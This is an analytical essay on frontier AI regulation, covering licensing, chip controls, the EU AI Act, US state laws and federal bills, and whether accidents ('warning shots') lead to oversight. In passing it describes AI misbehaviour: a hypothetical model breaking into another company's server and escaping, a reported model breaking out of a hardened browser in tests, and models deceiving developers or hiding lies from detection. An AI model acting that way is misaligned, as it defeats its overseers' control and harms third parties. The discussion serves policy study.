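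A regulator could enforce a licence by controlling chips. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a cryptographic licence to take part in a very large training run. The licence could expire after a set time, so the regulator could end a company's permission by not renewing it. Such chips would make rules much harder to evade, but whoever controlled the keys would have enormous power over the industry.

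Some legislators want to go further than *Certified Safe*. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would give a new federal department complete access to developers' infrastructure and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years on the worst offenders. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring government approval for training and release would generally be constitutional in the United States. No court has ruled on such a system for AI.

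Another objection is that licences would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and may help write the rules. Belfield replies that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and that smaller runs would be exempt. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. These replies seem convincing about the cost of paperwork but less convincing about delays. A large company can rely on revenue from its existing products during a six-month review, while a new one may run out of money.

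### What six months would buy

If the board takes two months to approve Alder's plan and three months to approve the release, then with the one-month pause, the model comes out six months later, in April instead of October. That would be fairly quick for drug regulation, where the final review alone takes 6 to 10 months, but it's a long time in AI. Officials may also have reason to take longer, since they get blamed for a dangerous model they approve but hardly at all for a useful one they delay.

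If the model would be worth $1 billion a month to Alder and its customers together, a six-month delay costs up to $6 billion. If the feared accident would do $200 billion of harm, the strict system has to lower its probability by 3 percentage points to be worth the delay (0.03 × $200 billion = $6 billion). A reduction that large seems quite possible for a model that broke into another company's server during training, but unlikely for one that did nothing alarming, in which case most of the six months would be wasted. A delay can also reduce safety in some ways, for example if the model would have helped other companies find and fix flaws in their software.

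The regulator could save time by reserving the full procedure for runs that show warning signs. Alder would register, start training in March as planned, and go before the board only after the model solved 55% of the hacking tasks. This would avoid the two-month wait at the start, but the model would train for two months before anyone outside Alder had checked whether its agents could escape or a thief could break in.

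## What has been proposed and what is law

If Alder were a real company and started its training run in March 2027, it would have duties in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. It would have to publish its safety practices, report some incidents and notify the EU that a very large model was coming. But it could start training without anyone's permission, and no official would have to see the 55% score on the hacking tasks. Legislators have proposed stricter rules several times, and twice such a bill reached a governor.

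### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and larger fines than any of the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and Alder's run is twelve times that size. Under Article 52, Alder must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice could arrive before training ends. This is the closest any current law comes to the strict system's registration step, though Alder doesn't have to wait for a reply.

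Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder had yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

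It is less clear how far the Act applies to training. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The recitals (explanatory notes at the front of the Act) also suggest that the rules don't cover a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe clearly has duties before release, but one that kept its best model for internal research might have very few duties to the Commission.

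### California, New York and Illinois

| | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Notice of large models; internal use doubtful |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Risk summaries for internal use |
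| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027 | Framework covers internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit | $3 million per violation | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Framework covers internal use |

California's SB 53 turned part of the companies' self-regulation into law. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that breaks its own framework can now face a fine. But it still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change them as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

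SB 53 also covers large developers' internal use of their own models. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They give officials some idea of what is happening inside a company, but the law gives nobody the power to stop the use they describe.

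The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the Alder example, the agent that copied files from another company's server injured nobody. Alder would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived Alder to get around Alder's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

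In 2026, California enacted two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 began as a proposal for voluntary certification by private bodies, and AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors register with the state. Both deal mainly with who does the checking, so they could be useful groundwork if California ever required audits of frontier developers.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees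 to raise concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and summarise the disclosures for their directors every quarter.

The Illinois auditors check whether a company complies with its own framework, according to the law firm FMG Law. A company can therefore pass by following a lax framework, as with the yearly procedural review at Anthropic. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators amended the bill to rule out lawsuits by private citizens.

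Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which includes practically every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models have passed the laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP so far, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

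The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not brought a frontier bill to Parliament. British officials therefore rely on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much less strict bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

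| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Before training | Write a safety protocol, secure the model, be able to shut it down fully | No separate duties |
| Before internal use | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; take reasonable care to prevent it | Follow the company's own framework |
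| Unreasonably dangerous models | No use beyond training and testing, no release | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duties |
| Employees who report risks | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

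SB 53 drops the most from SB 1047 in the rows about training and internal use. Under SB 1047, Alder would have needed a written protocol and a working shutdown before March. Before its staff used the model to write code for the model's successor, Alder would have had to assess the danger, and it couldn't have gone ahead if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Under SB 53, Alder must keep its own commitments and send the state a summary.

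The penalties also differ greatly. If the computing for Alder's run cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first serious violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 allows $1 million. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to delay a profitable model by a month, unless the company had many violations or the bad publicity hurt it.

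Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but SB 53 uses the same threshold. The bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above it.

A better argument against SB 1047, the vetoed bill, was that nobody knew what a court would consider an "unreasonable" risk from a model unlike any before it, so a cautious company might have held back a useful product. SB 53, which did become law, is easier to comply with and added some things that SB 1047 lacked, including the regular summaries on internal use. Wiener evidently doesn't consider the 2025 compromise final. He won a seat in Congress in November, and his national platform includes independently verified safety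 standards and fines for violating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### What New York and Washington gave up

New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The June version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

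The amendments also changed who counts as a large developer. The original test was $100 million spent on training compute, and the final one is $500 million in yearly revenue. The change spares well-funded companies that don't have much revenue yet.

Some parts of the Act survived or got stronger. Developers still have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's, and the final version set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists registration with state regulators among the duties that the state laws share. Developers register the company, so an official may know that Alder exists without knowing that it has started a training run.

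The federal government briefly required companies to report training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to demand reports from anyone training or planning to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to describe the planned training, how they would protect it and the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

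In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. Under that rule, Alder would have told the department in autumn 2026 about a run due to begin the following March. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. The order gave officials no power to block a run, and lawyers disputed whether the Defense Production Act covered such reports. But it was the only American rule that required companies to tell the government about frontier training in advance, and nothing binding has replaced it.

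Utah's HB 286 would have required developers above the usual 10^26 threshold to have public safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Members of Congress have introduced bills that range from compulsory tests to an outright ban, but none has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

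The oldest of the current proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and parameters. A company that refused couldn't deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

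The bill covers developers as soon as they take steps to start a training run, so officials could ask for detailed information about the training while it was still going on. But the prohibition on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use its model internally during a dispute.

A developer complies with the bill by taking part in the tests and supplying what the department asks for, and its model doesn't have to pass. If Alder's model did alarmingly well at breaking into networks, the department would give Alder a formal report and recommend ways to contain the model, and Alder could then release it. The sponsors seem to have intended this, because they describe the programme as a source of evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licences. It would also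 have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no later step or floor debate. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed another testing scheme in July 2026 as part of a broad AI framework. Crowell & Moring describe it as a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test and verify models, together with a ban on software meant to bypass the models' safety controls.

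### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much larger draft from June that would also have frozen state AI laws for three years. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July bill as the core of that draft without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research.

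The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begins at 10^26 FLOP and sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, registration, yearly outside audit |
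| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

This test is better designed than one based on revenue alone, because a start-up that has spent a billion dollars on AI would enter the large tier with only modest sales. It would stay outside the tier if it had no sales.

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its framework, as in Illinois. In the top tier, an independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the framework and safeguards themselves are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license only IVOs that had shown their independence from the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had already reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That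 gives IVOs a reason to check thoroughly and report problems in writing, which should help with the long-standing concern that companies will choose the most lenient checker.

The weak point is the definition of "good enough". Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose Alder's model would bring $20 billion in benefits and carried a 5% chance of a $200 billion accident. The expected harm is 0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion, so the model would seem to pass. Most people would want Alder to reduce a risk that large further before going ahead, especially if it could do so cheaply. An IVO might reasonably insist on this, but the definition doesn't clearly require it. The estimates would also be very uncertain, and a company has an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

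The bill is stronger on incidents. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one gets hurt. It also counts any unauthorised access to a model's parameters. Alder would therefore probably have to report its runaway agent. A company that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

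The emergency order reaches further into training than any other part of the bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations are crimes.

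The secretary can issue an order before a judge reviews the case, and the developer can then ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary has to justify it. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court first. The threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as in Anthropic's draft, so Alder's break-in would probably not meet it either.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could have ruled out an action like the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, or it could have led officials to give a different reason for it.

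For ordinary training, the bill requires much less. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but need not explain how it decides to start or continue a training run. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it to account for gains in efficiency. Most of the duties would also start later, with the first frameworks and audits due a year after enactment.

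The bill has another drawback for people who want stricter rules. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The federal bill is stronger than those laws in several ways, but states couldn't go further, for instance by auditing smaller developers.

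LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan then reworked it, and on November 19 she released a new summary in which the federal rules would be a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text.

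Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The law would then cover more of what happens inside companies between releases. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Kill switches and the superintelligence ban

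The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to maintain a technical way to shut down their systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that this could include cutting off users' access. A working switch would help in many kinds of accident, and most developers presumably want one anyway. As in the Hugging Face case, though, the bill would probably not cover a model still in training. Lieu plans to push for the bill again in the new Congress.

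Other members are working on narrower or less finished proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. Drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models, according to Politico reporting relayed by WLRN.

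The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is by far the strictest of the federal bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would stop the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This comes close to the strict system in the Alder example, but adds an initial pause and a permanent ban.

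Sanders and Casar say in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company that evaded the rules could face a "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, at least one of whom was speaking only for himself.

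It is hard to decide what the ban covers. The summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say today's best models already do this, while others would say they are nowhere near. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include giving real help with designing weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Crowell & Moring also lists the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests, so a literal reading might ban a product that companies already use.

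Supporters may welcome that result, since they think development has already gone too far. But a department enforcing such a definition would spend its first years arguing about which existing models to withdraw. A ban tied to particular test results would be easier to apply, though companies could train their models to score just below the threshold.

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, is planning a narrower bill. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until federal safeguards were in place. Crowell & Moring report that it would also create criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

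### How much of this is law

In the table, "enacted" means that a law has passed but the duty does not yet apply, and "in force" means that companies must comply now. "Enforced" would mean that a regulator had used the rule to penalise a developer. No cell has that label because there appear to have been no publicly known fines under any of these frontier rules by early December 2026. The United Kingdom has no column because it has none of these instruments in law.

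| | US federal | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | Required in 2023, repealed in 2025; proposed again | None | None | None | In force, within two weeks of knowing the threshold will be met |
| Safety framework or risk assessment | Proposed | In force | Enacted | Enacted | In force |
| Duties on internal use | Proposed | In force | Enacted | Enacted | Unclear |
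| Incident reports | Proposed | In force | Enacted | Enacted | In force |
| Compulsory outside audit | Proposed | Vetoed in SB 1047, absent from SB 53 | None | Enacted, from 2028 | None in the Act |
| Approval before training | Proposed | None | None | None | None |
| Approval before release | Proposed | None | None | None | None |
| Frontier-specific power to stop or withdraw a model | Proposed | None | None | None | In force, for models on the market |

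## The argument that an unsafe deployment leads to oversight

Anyone who expects the United States to require approval for frontier training needs some idea of what would bring such a law about. The usual answer is an accident. A company releases an unsafe system, people get hurt, and the government steps in, as it did with drugs and aeroplanes. The argument has four premises:

1. Unsafe AI systems will cause visible harm before they cause irreversible harm.
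2. The public and officials will trace the harm to its source.
3. They will demand control over that source.
4. Government can impose the control in time.

Some people use this argument only to predict that oversight will come. Others use it to justify delaying legislation, since an accident would show what a law should cover. The second use is riskier because it depends on the law coming before any irreversible harm, while the prediction can be correct even if the law comes late.

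### The debate over warning shots

People who write about AI risk call an early, survivable harm a "warning shot". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a fairly weak AI system seeks power its developers didn't intend it to have, and people notice and correct it. The system might, for example, lie to its users or break out of a test environment.

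Carlsmith accepts much of the argument. Weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. He expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he thinks a frightening enough failure could bring bans that would otherwise seem impossible. He mentions as precedents that nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in nuclear power use and that countries have largely avoided human cloning. He also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

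But Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to rely on this. A developer can notice a problem and fix only the symptom. If it penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to avoid just the lies that get detected. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. This undermines the first premise, because a year with few warnings could mean either that the systems are safer or that they hide their misbehaviour better. Some developers may also carry on even when the evidence is clear. Climate change is still getting worse, though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about it in the 1980s. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute, which makes the comparison less discouraging.

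The pseudonymous blogger lc defended the argument in the 2022 post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. Sceptics had pointed out that COVID-19 killed millions of people without leading to much preparation for the next pandemic. lc replied that a pandemic is a natural event with nobody obvious to blame, whereas an AI disaster would have a large technology company behind it. lc thinks Three Mile Island is a better comparison. That accident didn't conclusively kill anyone, but lc argues that it let activists get rules that made new nuclear plants uneconomic.

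Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that nuclear regulation had largely spared military uses, so AI regulation might likewise ban the public from buying powerful chips while letting the laboratories carry on. Another thought a large AI disaster would bring strong rules but a small one, which was more likely, would not. This is a serious problem for the argument, since a disaster big enough to guarantee a law may do too much harm to serve as a warning.

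In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) doubts that people would trace the harm to AI. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and causes several thousand deaths. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, so campaigners can't rely on a disaster to persuade the public.

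Even if people blame AI for a disaster, they may not want less of it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, points out that a survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a fairly weak system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world quickly needed better AI for defence. The supplement compares this with experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Governments did not ban these worldwide after COVID-19, although many people thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic.

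The same supplement gives a counterexample. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks as a reason to do so, though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. A prepared group can sometimes use a crisis to get what it already wanted, so a small AI accident might lead to a much bigger law than it seemed to justify.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* combines many of these doubts in a list of conditions. The event has to happen early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to connect it with AI and turn against further development, and someone has to have a response ready. The post's examples suggest that vividness depends more on how much an event disrupts ordinary life than on how technically serious it is. In 2015, a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours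 but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, did not reach its control systems, but it caused queues for petrol and led the White House to get involved. An AI agent that escaped from a test environment might alarm researchers far more than voters.

### How an event becomes a law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on how issues get the attention of the US government. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon described three "streams" of activity: problems competing for attention, policies that people have prepared as solutions, and politics (who holds power, what interest groups want, and how officials read the public mood). A new law has a chance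 when the three streams meet, and people who have been promoting a policy try to use that moment.

An accident directly changes only the stream of problems. It may also shift the public mood, but it doesn't produce a bill or change how many seats each party holds in the Senate.

Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's idea more precise. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or suggests that harm could follow, mainly to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) adds that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't create new policy by itself. The opportunity is also short, and opponents can often win by delaying until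 the alarm fades and people start to consider what the remedy would cost.

Some AI accidents would fit this definition well. A cyberattack by a runaway agent would be sudden, and even a near miss could count because it suggests future harm. An accident during training would fit less well, because the company would usually learn of it first and could prepare its own account. Harms that develop slowly would fit worst. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, partly because it developed gradually and experts had expected something like it, although it had a huge effect on Congress's agenda.

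DeLeo and colleagues note that when an event seems unforeseeable, those in charge can blame chance instead of human failure. After an accident, an AI company could say that nobody had expected the model to behave as it did, but that would be harder to believe if the company's own safety framework had listed the danger.

Repeated events seem to matter more than single ones. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, one-off events tend not to lead to new policy, which usually needs accumulated experience. This fits an older theory about why policy often stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Frontier companies have something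 close to such a monopoly over training, because they write the safety frameworks and hold most of the information. A series of accidents could break it by bringing in people who see training as a matter of public safety.

### Three laws and two failures

| Event | Deaths | What Congress did | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | More than 100 | Passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, signed June 25, 1938 | About 8 months |
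| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | Thousands of babies, nearly all outside the US | Passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, signed October 10, 1962 | About 11 months |
| Mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, June 30, 1956 | 128 | Passed the Federal Aviation Act, signed August 23, 1958 | About 26 months |
| Shooting at Sandy Hook school, December 14, 2012 | 26 at the school | Senate blocked wider background checks on April 17, 2013 | Failed after 4 months |
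| Cambridge Analytica, reported March 2018 | None | Passed no general privacy law | None after more than 8 years |

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a liquid version of a new drug against infections. Its maker, a company in Tennessee, used a poisonous solvent similar to antifreeze and didn't test the product for toxicity, which the law didn't require (*Elixirs, diluents*, 1995). That article counts 105 deaths, while USP, which sets American standards for medicines, gives 107. Inspectors tracked down all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. If people had drunk what the inspectors found, with the same results, more than 4,000 might have died. The government could still stop this harm because it had physical bottles to find. Recovering every copy of a stolen AI model would be much harder.

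Reformers had already been trying to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933. According to the FDA's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), most of the arguments had been resolved by 1937 but the bill had stalled, and the deaths "hastened final enactment". The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* adds that the public outcry reshaped the bill's provisions on drugs. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

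Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it without more evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working since 1959 on a drug bill that was largely about high prices. After newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months, though without his main measures on prices. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked, though thalidomide's problem was its safety. It also required the FDA to approve each drug application, whereas applications had previously taken effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

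The aviation law took longer. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where pilots had to watch for each other, killing all 128 people on board. Congress increased funding for air traffic control, but it created a new Federal Aviation Agency only after two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people in the spring of 1958. This supports the idea that laws follow an accumulation of events. Airlines also had a commercial reason to accept better air traffic control, because people fly less when they are afraid of crashes.

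After the Sandy Hook shooting, the harm was obvious, and most people blamed guns at least in part. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A proposal from Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Opponents correctly pointed out that the checks wouldn't have stopped the Sandy Hook gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings often dominate the agenda without changing policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after the shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and almost ten years after Sandy Hook.

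Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 under existing powers. In 2022, a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. States sometimes act when Congress does not. California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, and New York tightened its gun laws a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting.

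### What made the difference

The number of deaths doesn't explain these results very well. Sandy Hook killed fewer people than the elixir did, but thalidomide did very little harm in the United States and still led to a law. The 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska killed nobody directly, but Birkland found that public outrage over it ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil cleanup legislation.

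Having a bill ready clearly helps, and it probably explains much of how quickly the laws passed in 1938 and 1962. But gun control and privacy also had proposals ready. The more important difference seems to be how much organised opposition remained. Most of the arguments over the drug bill were settled before the deaths, while the gun bill faced an old conflict between the parties and a rule that let a minority of senators block it.

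It also matters whether the remedy fits the event. A toxicity test would have caught the poisonous solvent, and better traffic control might well have kept the airliners apart. Cambridge Analytica's harm was much harder to show, because most users couldn't tell whether the company had affected them. Drugs and aviation also each had a federal agency already, so Congress could expand that agency's powers or build a stronger agency from it.

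Frontier AI combines features of these cases. Several bills are ready, and most accidents would involve an identifiable company. But the government's testing office is tiny, and the evidence needed to trace an accident would often be in the company's logs. Five cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, especially since they come from such different periods of American politics.

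### Why the remembered cases mislead

Carpenter and Sin (2007) write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a crisis, a tragedy or a scandal. Most safety laws may have followed such an event, but that doesn't tell us how often a tragedy leads to a law.

Suppose there are 100 serious accidents over some period and 15 of them lead to a law, while another 5 laws pass without any accident. A historian who starts from the laws will find that 75% of them (15 of 20) followed an accident, even though 85% of the accidents led to no law. Only the second figure helps predict what happens after the next accident. People would also probably have forgotten the elixir if no law had followed it.

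A fair test would start with a list of accidents and then look for laws. Birkland's *After Disaster* comes closer to this by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In Birkland's account, Three Mile Island looks like a weaker precedent than it does in lc's argument, which relies on it most. Its results were less concrete than those of the Exxon Valdez spill, which Birkland attributes to its less tangible effects and a debate that was already highly polarised. American power companies had also been ordering far fewer reactors for several years before the accident, so the regulation that followed can't explain the whole decline.

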